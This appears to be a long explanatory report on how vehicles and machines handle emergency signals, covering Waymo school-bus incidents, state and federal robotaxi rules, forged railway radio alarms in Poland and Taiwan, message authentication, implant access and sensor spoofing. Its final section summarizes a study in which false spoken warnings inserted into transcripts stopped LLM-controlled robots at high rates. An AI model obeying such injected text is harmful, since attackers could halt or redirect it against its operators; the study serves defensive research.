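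Peña's claim could be true, but these figures don't establish it. Twenty-three violations in about half a school year is a rate of about 46 per school year. If human drivers commit 10,000 in a school year, Waymo's cars do better than them only if they account for more than about 0.46% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. If human violations have fallen, as Peña said the district had reported, Waymo's share would have to be larger. Waymo's figure of "thousands" of encounters is national, so it can't be used to calculate the company's share in Austin.

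Waymo also said it had met with the district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This suggests that the company thought recognizing the lights was at least part of the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The school year had been running for only about three months by then, so if the incidents came from the whole school year, about two-thirds of them would have occurred after the update even if it had changed nothing.

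Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, so the lack of citations may partly reflect fewer encounters with school buses.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the Austin violations had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

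Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings by the NTSB. The worker's answer removed the car's reason to stay stopped, though the worker did not order it to pass the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and nobody was hurt.

The question combined two others, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a worker's "no" could have been an answer to either. Separate questions would have made a mistake easier to notice, especially if the car's software already had a high-confidence answer to one of them.

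The software could also have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a final decision. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are on, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are on is still:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

If passing a loading bus is on average 20 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay stopped whenever this probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. The probability here is higher, so the car should wait and perhaps ask a second worker. Waymo has not published the real error rates, but whatever they are, lifting a protective override because of one person's answer, against clear evidence from the car's own cameras, makes that person a single point of failure.

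Later the same month, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit a child who had run into the road. She reported minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, and NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Unlike the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the Waymo stopped in its lane and moved to the curb only when remote staff directed it to.

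### California's rules

California has gone furthest in setting out what companies owe to emergency crews. *Vehicle Code section 38751*, which Counsel Stack publishes in full, came into operation on July 1, 2026. It applies to cars without a human operator on board and has four main parts:

- **Telephone line.** A remote human operator must pick up calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.
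- **Voice link.** Each car must have a two-way device through which an official standing nearby can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds.
- **Manual override.** If a car has a system that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to that system and train them to use it.
- **Area orders.** An official can send an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

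The thirty-second limit covers only the time to reach a person, and a dispatcher on hold during the December 2025 power cut waited far longer. The two-minute limit covers only the time the company has to send the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. A car moving at 8 m/s travels almost a kilometer in two minutes, so it could still drive into the area before the company has to act.

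The official must state how long the order will last and can extend it. An earlier version of the bill instead required the official to tell the company when the situation had cleared, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. An order that expires automatically won't keep a street closed for days if somebody forgets to cancel it, but it can expire before the emergency is over.

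The state can now also enforce its rules by reducing a company's fleet, hours or area of service. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, and it rarely did either. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, and the committee found it unclear what the department would do with one.

A second law, Senate Bill 1246, will add to these duties from July 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists its main provisions. Companies must acknowledge each area order within two minutes. They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, and immediately send a local technician when a car obstructs traffic or an official asks for one. If a car blocks emergency work for more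 than 30 minutes, a city or county can seek a penalty of up to $10,000.

The League of California Cities supported the bill because companies had no duty to help on the spot, so local crews could be left to deal with a stranded car (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier version that required one remote worker for every three cars and a technician to arrive within ten minutes, regardless of distance and traffic. It argued that a fixed ratio does not account for how often cars need help.

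That objection is reasonable, since a ratio could be wasteful on a normal day and still too low in a power cut. The signed law requires capacity instead, but a connection is of little use if nobody is free to answer. The penalty also starts late, since an ambulance can lose five critical minutes while the company stays well within the 30-minute limit.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorization before they operate driverless vehicles commercially. They must also provide a plan that explains to first responders how to contact the company's support staff, recognize whether the car is driving itself and remove it from the road. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas relies mainly on its power over authorization, while California also sets response times.

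The federal government has announced more than it has required. In its letter, NHTSA promised to meet with developers by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that did not address the problem. The agency was already drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless cars since 2017 and developing performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A national strategy followed in September, but it is not binding. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require an emergency hotline and a federal rule on how driverless cars must support first responders, but Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

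In October, NHTSA proposed a standard for cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) notes that the lamps would be optional. A lamp would let a police officer see at once that shouting orders at the driver would not work. One member of the public objected that the lamps would also help motorists exploit the cars' caution, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

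Federal action could also weaken California's rules. A legal analysis in Inside Global Tech points out that the voice link and a required indicator that the vehicle is driving itself concern vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates, so federal law may override them. The telephone line and area orders look less vulnerable because they concern how a company runs its service.

### Who may close an area to driverless cars

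California's definition of an emergency official includes, but "is not limited to", dispatchers, police officers and first responders. A broad definition saves time because the first firefighter at a gas leak can send the order without finding a superior. It also means tens of thousands of people could redirect a whole fleet, and two of them might send conflicting orders about the same street.

A sensible division would let anyone at the scene direct a single car, while orders to all the cars in an area would go through a dispatch center. Dispatchers know about other incidents nearby and can avoid sending the cars down the street that the ambulances are using. Going through the center adds perhaps half a minute, and a police officer could still send the order directly if the center did not respond.

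The law sets no method for checking that an order is genuine. It allows any "commonly available" means of communication, which could include an ordinary phone call. Officials who want to send orders must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to give them the necessary information. The company could use that step to issue credentials or record a number to call back.

Larger orders should require more checking. Suppose that wrongly closing one block for half an hour does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real order does 20. By the formula for false and missed activations, the company should obey if the order has more than a 5% chance of being real. If the order covers the whole city and wrongly obeying it would do 400 units of harm, the threshold rises to 95%. Ignoring a real citywide emergency would also do more harm, but such an emergency is easier to confirm because many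 sources will report it. The company can therefore obey small orders at once and check them afterwards, and call back before obeying a very large one.

### When a car cannot get out

An order to leave does little good if a car is stuck in traffic. If a closed area is 600 m across, a car at its center needs about 40 seconds to leave at 8 m/s, but ten minutes in traffic moving at 0.5 m/s. Fire hoses or police tape may also block every exit.

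California's rules do not settle what happens when a car is boxed in and cannot leave the closed area. California DMV states that cars already inside must exit and that violations can lead to restrictions, "depending on the circumstances". Commenters said the department's original definition of the closed area went beyond the statute, and the department then revised the definition to match the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The statute only requires the company to direct its cars to leave, so a company that does this has probably complied even if its car is boxed in and blocking a fire crew.

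An area order should not by itself permit a car to drive on the wrong side of the road or cross a fire hose to leave. A car that can't leave within a minute or so should look for a place where a fire engine can get past, stop there and report its position. If it keeps moving in search of an exit, it could get in the way several times instead of once. If the car has passengers, remote staff also have to decide whether the passengers are safer in the car or on foot, which depends on the type of emergency, such as a traffic accident or a gas leak.

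### Moving a car without asking the company

Local control matters most when the connection has failed or the company's staff are overwhelmed. In Austin, an officer could drive the car away. But California requires companies to share an override system only if the car has one. Chemello (2026) raises the question of how responders would override a car built without manual controls in *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way*. Such a car may be impossible to move without the company or a tow truck. NHTSA's proposed lighting rules would make these cars easier to build by removing the requirement for a manual turn signal control.

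If any firefighter can use a control, a thief might learn to use it too. An untrained person using it could injure a passenger or someone beside the car, and a crew with a patient to treat may have nobody free to operate it.

Most of these risks come from being able to drive the car anywhere, which responders rarely need. A local control could require a responder's key or code, move the car only at walking speed and only while someone holds a button, and stop after 30 m unless the company extends the limit. The car's sensors would still keep it from hitting anyone. Thirty meters is enough to clear a fire hydrant or an ambulance's path at most scenes, and a thief would gain little from it. Remote staff could handle longer moves, since there is usually time to call them.

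## Forged and lost emergency signals

California's new law lets officials order driverless cars out of an area but does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. Railways have dealt with the same problem for much longer. On many lines, one radio signal can stop every train nearby, no matter who sends it.

### Why railways left the channel open

Suppose a track worker finds a landslide on the line. The stop order has to reach trains the worker knows nothing about, some of which may belong to other companies and carry 30-year-old radios. It also has to work at once, because a train at 40 m/s covers 400 m in the ten seconds it might take to enter a password. Any check on the sender can fail, for instance because a password has expired, and a real alarm then doesn't stop the train.

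A needless stop seemed almost harmless compared with a collision, since the signals protect a stopped train. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop, then under the formula for weighing false and missed activations, the train should stop whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.001% chance of being real, as almost every alarm does.

Designers also assumed that outsiders would not have a suitable radio. Police forces, airports and railways use TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s. According to a comment in CPO Magazine, its designers treated possession of an authorized radio as the security boundary. That assumption failed once suitable equipment became cheap.

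The calculation also assumes that false alarms are accidental, rare and randomly timed. Someone who forges alarms can send dozens in a weekend and time them to do the most harm.

### Poland, August 2023

Polish railways use an unauthenticated "radio-stop" signal that triggers the emergency brakes of trains within range. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that someone broadcast it in the province of West Pomerania during the night of August 25, 2023, delaying more than 20 train services. More false signals followed in other parts of the country. On Sunday, August 27, three of them stopped several trains in the northeastern province of Podlaskie, and police arrested two men there the same day, one of them a police officer.

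Reports differ on how many trains were stopped. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* mentions 20, while Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) gives nearly 100 in at least four regions. The lower figure may cover only the first night in West Pomerania.

The company that runs the tracks said that the West Pomeranian signals had affected only the timetable and had not endangered passengers. This supports the old view that a false stop is safe, though such stops can still help someone who wants to disrupt a country. Some railway radios had also played the Russian national anthem. Because the channel was open, the signals could plausibly have been either sabotage or pranks. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilize Poland, and pointed to the October election and the war in Ukraine. The security website Niebezpiecznik thought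 the signals were most likely pranks, and noted that similar incidents had happened before.

False alarms can also make real ones less effective. A dispatcher who has dealt with three false stops in a morning may let the trains proceed too soon after the fourth.

The lasting fix is a digital radio system that checks each radio before it can join the network. Poland was already planning to move most of its trains to such a system, GSM-R, which is based on mobile phone technology. Such a change takes years because a train with only the new radio can't receive an alarm from a worker with only the old one, so the railway has to keep the open channel running until everyone has switched.

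### The brake link on American freight trains

A North American freight train can be more than 2 km long. Its air brakes come on when the pressure drops in a pipe that runs the length of the train. The drop travels no faster than sound, so on a 2 km train it takes at least six seconds to reach the last car. A device on the last car can also let air out of the pipe when it receives a radio command from the locomotive. The pressure then falls from both ends, so the drop reaches the middle in about three seconds.

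CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory the US cybersecurity agency first published in July 2025, describes the authentication on this link as weak. Each message carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The checksum can reveal that interference has garbled the message, but it doesn't identify the sender, because calculating it requires no secret.

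An attacker could use forged commands to stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, according to CISA. The risk of brake failure undermines the case for an open channel, which was based on the assumption that a forged message could at worst stop the train.

CISA knew of no such attack when it last updated the advisory in September 2025. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, says an attacker could control a train's brakes from a long way off with inexpensive equipment. But Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek that widespread attacks are unlikely because an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Butera's argument is stronger against a nationwide shutdown than against an attack on a single train.

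Neil Smith found the flaw in 2012 and later learned that somebody had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. He says the association wanted proof from a real railway instead of a laboratory, which was difficult to provide because a test could endanger the train. This standard of proof is hard to defend for an emergency brake, since fully meeting it would mean causing an accident.

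The association is pursuing new equipment and protocols. The railroads have to upgrade about 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains, and they expected to start in 2026. In the meantime, CISA's general advice, such as putting control systems behind firewalls, does little to protect a radio link that an attacker can reach from beside the track. If the new devices still accept the old messages so that they can work with older locomotives, an attacker can keep forging those messages even after the upgrade.

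### Checking who sent a message

Authentication replaces "whoever has a radio" with "whoever has the key". In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The railway stores the same secret key, a long random number, in the sender's radio and the receiver's.
2. The sender's radio adds the current time or a counter to the message.
3. It runs the message, the time or counter, and the key through a standard formula, which produces a short code. It sends the code along with the message.
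4. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two codes differ, the sender did not have the key or somebody has changed the message.
5. The receiver checks the time or counter. If the message is too old or the number has already come up, someone is replaying a recording of a genuine message.
6. The railway replaces the keys at regular intervals, and immediately if a radio goes missing.

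A counter needs no clock, but the receiver must remember the last number from each sender. A train that has just arrived from another region won't have those numbers, so a timestamp is usually better for an alarm to all trains in an area. The sender's and receivers' clocks must then agree to within a few seconds.

Authentication adds little delay to a stop order. On a slow link that carries 1,000 bits per second, a 32-bit authentication code and a 32-bit counter would add 64 milliseconds, in which a train at 300 km/h travels about 5 m. A forger guessing the code has one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt, and would need about 14 years on average at ten attempts per second.

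Authenticating alarms is harder when any sender must be able to reach any receiver. If 2,000 radios share one key, a single stolen radio exposes all of them, and the railway has to change the key in the other 1,999. Separate keys limit the damage, but every train must then be able to check every sender. A worker's radio can instead authenticate itself to a control center, which passes the alarm on under its own key. Trains then need only the center's key, but the alarm fails if the center is down.

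The railway also has to decide what a train should do when an alarm fails the check. Ignoring it would be dangerous, because the sender may be a real worker whose key has expired. The train could treat the alarm as weak evidence and slow down enough that the driver can stop within the distance they can see, while the control center tries to reach the sender. A forger could still cause delays, but smaller ones.

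### Taiwan, April 2026

At 11:23 p.m. on April 5, 2026, the control center of Taiwan's high-speed railway received a general alarm, the signal for a major accident, although none had occurred. On October 7, prosecutors charged a university student over the alarm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). They say he acted out of curiosity about radio technology and are seeking a two-year prison sentence. His lawyer had said that he pressed the button by mistake.

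Thubron notes in *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains* that some early reports counted three trains and others four. According to the indictment, as summarized in UDN's *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*, three trains were carrying passengers and the fourth was empty, which explains the difference. The indictment also clarifies that drivers braked by hand after the center's computer automatically forwarded the alarm to trains near the sender.

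The 48 minutes in the indictment are the combined delay of the four trains, an average of 12 minutes each. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* instead describes the figure as a disruption of the entire network. Service resumed after 20 minutes, at 11:43 p.m., according to Gândul's *Un student a spart sistemul de comunicații al trenurilor de mare viteză*, which relays the *Taipei Times*.

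After the alarm reached the trains, the control center called back the sender, who gave contradictory answers and then switched off the radio, according to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*. The alarm appeared to come from one of the railway's own radios, but staff found that radio locked in a storage cabinet while its holder was on leave, according to UDN's *「玩無線電」近2年…男大生盜接高鐵無線電 警方搜出10個對講機*.

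The center was right to stop the trains before checking the signal. During a 30-second call, a train at 300 km/h would have traveled another 2.5 km. A quick way to confirm the sender's identity would still have helped the center decide when the trains could move again.

### Nineteen years with the same keys

Unlike the Polish radio stop, the Taiwanese system was meant to block outsiders. A member of parliament said the student had got past seven layers of verification. But The Next Web reports that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years, apparently because it had never set a schedule for renewing them.

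A key becomes less trustworthy with age even if nobody breaks the cryptography. Technicians copy it into new radios, old radios leave the building for repair or disposal, and employees leave. Suppose a key has a 2% chance of leaking each year. After 19 years, the chance that it has leaked is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. If the railway changes the key every year, the chance that the current one has leaked never exceeds 2%, and a thief can use a stolen key for at most a year.

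However, it isn't certain that old keys let the student in. The prosecutors say the system could not verify whether a user was authorized. heise online reports that the radio traffic may not have been encrypted at all. Crystal Tu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defense institute, told Domino Theory that the student probably obtained the settings of the railway's radios instead of breaking the encryption, and she blames poor control of the devices. Police also arrested an acquaintance of the student on suspicion of supplying those settings.

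These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a radio that copies the identity and settings of a genuine one can pass every check that relies on them. Seven such checks then give little more protection than one. Regularly renewing the keys and settings would eventually have made a leaked set useless, wherever it came from.

TETRA has another weakness that renewal alone does not remove. A network can check a radio when it logs on, but this does not authenticate each message the radio later sends. OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, warns of this weakness and reports that many operators and vendors believe the logon check does authenticate later messages. It calls the Taiwanese incident a mild example of the possible consequences. In 2023, three Midnight Blue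 researchers, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, published the first detailed public study of TETRA's security, *All cops are broadcasting*. It notes that the standard's authentication and encryption methods were secret, which prevented outsiders from assessing them.

After the incident, Taiwan's Railway Bureau required the company to monitor its radio network, renew the identity codes and manage its devices better. By September, the company had done all three, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*. It had also added encrypted identity verification and a system that detects when a radio registers from an unexpected place. The detection system could expose a copied radio even if its keys are correct. The encrypted verification will help most if it covers every alarm, not only the log-on.

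### Certificates for cars

In vehicle-to-vehicle messaging, cars broadcast their position, speed and braking about ten times a second. If all cars shared one secret key, it would not stay secret for long, because anyone who bought a car could try to extract it. Each car therefore signs its messages with a private key that it never gives out. Other cars can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to produce one.

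A receiving car must also check that the public key belongs to a legitimate device. An authority confirms this in a short signed statement called a certificate. The certificate can also limit what the device may broadcast. For example, only an emergency vehicle's certificate would allow it to broadcast that it is on a call with its siren on, so the same message from a private car would fail the check.

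Certificates could make it easy to track a car. To prevent this, the American scheme, the Security Credential Management System, gives each car a supply of short-lived certificates that don't identify the owner, and the car keeps switching between them. The authority can revoke the certificates of a device that misbehaves. Checking signatures takes computing power. With 100 cars in range, a car receives about 1,000 messages a second, so it may check only those that would change how it drives.

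A valid certificate does not make a message true. A faulty satellite receiver can place a car 20 m from its real position, and an owner who tampers with the sensors can make the car report braking that never happened. In both cases, the signature is perfectly valid. (A fake siren or a misleading road sign carries no signature at all, so authentication can't help there.)

If a signed message reports a car braking hard 50 m ahead, but the receiving car's radar has a clear view of that stretch and finds it empty, the car should trust the radar. But such messages are most useful when the braking car is around a bend or behind a truck, where the receiving car's sensors can't detect it. The receiving car could then ease off the accelerator at once and brake hard only when its own sensors or a second vehicle confirm the danger. An attacker could fake the second vehicle by using several of one car's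 certificates to pose as several cars, so the certificate scheme has to limit how many of a car's certificates are valid at the same time.

Revoking a device's certificate protects cars only after the authority has found that the device is sending false messages. If cars download the list of revoked certificates once a day, they can go on accepting those messages for up to a day after that. A signed message is therefore a good reason for a car to slow down, but the car should not cross into the oncoming lane when a message is its only evidence of an ambulance.

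### When the radio goes silent

On the evening of June 23, 2026, the GSM-R radio system that connects train drivers and control centers in Germany failed, and all trains stopped, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Ausfall des Zugfunks* (2026). The loss of the radio itself triggered the stop. Without the radio, a dispatcher who learned of an obstacle on the line could not have warned the drivers.

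The railway attributed the failure to the planned replacement of a component in the radio system, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Funkstörung bei der Bahn*. Finding the fault took 90 minutes. The railway then used a fully redundant system to restore the radio immediately, and the first trains left half an hour later. The backup evidently did not take over automatically when the main system failed.

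The stop protected the trains but caused serious disruption. Kosmo's *Bahn-Blackout in Deutschland* (2026) describes passengers stranded across the country and turbulent scenes at the station in Gelsenkirchen, where a large concert had just ended. Trains also stopped crossing the Austrian border, although Austria's network was not directly affected. The trains couldn't all restart at once, partly because accelerating them takes so much energy. About half of the freight trains were still standing the next morning, and their industry association expected the backlog to last for days. As with the robotaxis in San Francisco, a response that is safe for one vehicle caused much more trouble when thousands of vehicles stopped together.

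That night, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bahn steht still* (2026) still listed the possibility of an attack among the unknowns. A driver who has lost radio contact can't tell whether a component has failed or someone is jamming the signal by drowning it out with noise. If trains stop when they lose the radio signal, jamming has the same effect as a forged stop order. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs no key and sends no message to check.

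Authentication is still useful because an attacker can do less by jamming signals than by forging them. Jamming can only trigger the response that the designers chose for a lost signal, and it can't order a train to release its brakes. It also works only within range of the transmitter and only while the transmitter is on, which gives the police a signal to trace. A forged stop, by contrast, takes only a moment to send, and if the stop latches, the train stays halted after the forger has left.

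For a train, a needless stop is usually better than a missed alarm. If designers let trains carry on when the radio is silent, a jammer could block a genuine warning of a landslide, and the train would run into it. A driverless car depends less on its connection because it can detect most dangers with its own sensors. If it loses the connection, it can keep driving for a while, avoid places where it might need remote help, and park if the connection does not return.

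The machine has to wait before it treats missing signals as an emergency. Suppose a train expects a signal every second and 5% of the signals get lost at random. If it stops after one missing signal, it will make a needless stop about every 20 seconds. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to one every 2.3 hours, and waiting for six reduces it to one every two years. In those six seconds, a train at 300 km/h travels 500 m. Real losses come in clusters, for example in tunnels, so the railway has to measure how long the clusters last. No waiting time prevents stops caused by a jammer, who can keep transmitting.

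A second channel with a different frequency and equipment makes jamming harder. Dividing the network into regions that can run independently would limit how far a failure spreads. Kosmo reports that the German failure seemed at first to affect only Bavaria and then spread to the whole country.

### Locks on implants

Strict authentication can endanger a patient with an implanted defibrillator. Doctors adjust these devices by radio. In 2008, a team led by Daniel Halperin showed in the laboratory that an outsider could change the settings of a commercial model and make it deliver a shock. Requiring the patient's key for every command could prevent this, but if the patient collapses on vacation, the emergency doctor won't have the key and may urgently need to read the device or stop it from giving unnecessary shocks.

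A lock could do more harm than good. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 2,000 out of a million patients need urgent access each year at a hospital that doesn't have their key, and that 1% of those 2,000 die because of the delay. The lock then causes 20 deaths a year, so it is justified only if it prevents more than 20 deaths a year from attacks. It therefore needs a form of emergency access that any doctor can use but attackers can't.

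*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008), by Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno, proposes that a patient with a medical implant wear a second device, for example on the wrist. The implant accepts commands only from authorized equipment while the patient wears the device, and from any equipment once someone takes it off. An emergency room doctor can remove it in seconds without a password or a phone call.

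Two other approaches are to give access to anyone who is close enough, or to anyone who declares an emergency and leaves a record:

| Way in | What the doctor does | What an attacker has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Holds the programming equipment against the patient's chest | Get equally close, or fake the distance | Strangers also get close, for instance on a crowded train |
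| Worn device | Takes it off | Remove it, or block its signal | The patient may forget to wear it, or its battery may run out |
| Logged emergency access | Declares an emergency, and the implant records it | Declare a false emergency | The record does not prevent the harm |

Proximity is the simplest option for everyone, but the implant has to measure distance reliably. Signal strength is a poor measure because a powerful transmitter far away can seem close. Timing a sound is more reliable because an attacker can't make sound travel faster. Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 10 cm and 15 milliseconds to travel 5 m.

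If the worn device's battery runs out, doctors can still treat the patient, but the patient is no longer protected from attackers. This is probably the right trade-off while attacks are much rarer than medical emergencies. However, because losing the signal removes a restriction, an attacker who jams the link could make the implant respond as if someone had taken the device off. The worn device could vibrate when it loses contact, so that a conscious patient notices and can move away.

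Logged access suits a hospital's computer system, where each user has an account and the hospital can discipline someone who looks at records without a reason. An implant may not know who is sending a command, so its log might contain only a time and the number of a stolen programming device. The log also comes too late if the command was fatal. It would be more useful if emergency access allowed only a few actions, such as reading the device and pausing treatment for a few minutes, and permanent changes still required the key. But even a short pause can be fatal if the patient's heart goes into a dangerous rhythm, so the implant should also require the doctor's equipment to be within a few centimeters and resume treatment as soon as the equipment moves away.

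## False warnings that reach sensors and language models

Authentication can show that a stop order came from someone entitled to send it. But an obstacle, a road sign or a shout can't be authenticated this way, so a machine can only judge whether it is plausible. This is a weaker test, because a false warning can be as plausible as a true one, as when a prankster shouts "Stop!" the way a worried parent would.

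### False objects and false positions

An attacker can make a sensor detect an object that isn't there, which can cause a car to brake unnecessarily. An attacker can also keep a sensor from detecting a real object, which can cause the car to hit somebody.

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that newer sensors make false objects harder to create. These sensors randomly vary the timing of their laser pulses and give the pulses a recognizable pattern, so an attacker's light is less likely to match. However, these features give less protection against the more dangerous kind of attack, in which the attacker hides real objects from the sensor.

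Success rates mean little without the test conditions. For example, *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes hiding an object from a lidar at an attack distance of 5 m. A car that drives past a stationary attacker at 10 m/s stays within 5 m for at most a second. The researchers also tried the attack with moving equipment, but only to see whether it was feasible.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) examines how false lidar points affect localization, in which a machine works out its position by comparing successive lidar scans. The false points caused severe position errors in nearly 100% of real-world trials with each of three localization programs. The test rig resembled a small mobile robot and carried only a lidar and a motion sensor. The result is worrying for such robots, but it doesn't show how a car that also uses cameras, satellite positioning and a map would react.

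False satellite signals have made vehicles leave the road or break traffic rules, according to *SoK* (2025), an overview of attacks on vehicle sensors. But attackers can often control the false position only to within meters, and modern driving systems reduce the effect by combining the satellite position with data from other sensors. An error of a few meters can put a car in the wrong lane, but attackers this imprecise can't reliably choose where it ends up.

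### Checking one piece of evidence against another

The usual defense is to compare readings from different sensors. If the lidar detects a car ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. An attacker can get a false object past this check only by making it appear in both sensors' data at the same place and time.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), researchers inserted matching false objects into camera and lidar data. The detection software detected them as real objects in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). Matching the false camera and lidar data would be harder on a moving car, but the result shows that agreement between sensors does not prove an object is real. Voting among sensors works best when their errors are independent, and an attacker can make them err together.

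Sensors can also depend on each other. *SoK* points out that some systems use satellite positions to correct their lidar data for the car's own motion, so a false satellite signal can distort what the lidar detects.

The way a car combines two sensors determines whether it is easier for an attacker to make it stop or to hide a pedestrian from it. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both agree, deceiving one sensor is enough to hide the pedestrian. The car should therefore at least slow down when only one sensor detects a person.

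Real objects also behave consistently over time. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between two measurements a tenth of a second apart, so a pedestrian who seems to jump 3 m in that time is probably a false detection. A solid object hides what is behind it, so if the lidar still measures the road surface behind a supposed truck, there is probably no truck.

Checking detections over time delays braking and can also cause the system to reject real people. A child who runs out from behind a van appears as suddenly as a false object does, but needs the fastest response.

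A map can show that a satellite position is wrong because it falls in the middle of a river, or that a speed-limit sign doesn't belong on that road. But maps go out of date, and they don't include the temporary signs that police put up in an emergency.

A skilled attacker may pass both the motion and map checks if the false positions fit the car's actual movements and the road network, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). The attacker often has to know the vehicle's location, route and destination, which are easier to find out for a bus than for a taxi.

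### Robots that act on what they hear

Some newer robots use a language model to choose their actions. The model receives camera images, the operator's instructions and a transcript of nearby speech, so a spoken warning becomes part of its text input. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether false warnings could stop such a robot. A robot is supposed to stop when somebody warns it, so the attacker doesn't have to make the model break any rules.

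Researchers simulated a home robot that had to choose among 25 actions, such as picking up an object, alerting a person or stopping. For each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a household scene, the current task and the transcript. The researchers had inserted short warnings into the transcript. They tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

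With ordinary instructions, the models stopped for between 9.6% and 40.4% of single false warnings, but in fewer than 0.5% of trials without one. The rates were much higher for the six most effective warnings, especially in combination:

| False warnings before one decision | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
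| Two different ones | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the highest figure, 98.3%, to conversations of several turns, but it comes from these tests of single decisions.)

Repeating a warning had little effect or made the robot less likely to stop. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as corroboration, since one warning could be a mistake but two different ones point to a real emergency. This reasoning is sound if the warnings are independent, but nothing in the transcript shows that both came from the same prankster. The models' explanations for stopping included two or more kinds of signal in 63% of cases after different warnings and 46% after repeated ones.

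Part of the effect may arise simply because two different warnings give the model two chances to respond to one. If these chances were independent, the rates for single warnings would predict that two would stop Gemini in 93% of trials, GPT-5-Nano in 87%, InternVL in 62% and Qwen in 91%. Only GPT-5-Nano clearly exceeded the predicted rate, and Gemini fell well short.

Steinberg and Gal tested this explanation by comparing pairs of similar warnings with pairs that mixed different kinds. The mixed pairs worked in 31.3% of trials and the similar pairs in 28.0%. This small difference supports their corroboration hypothesis, but both mechanisms may be at work.

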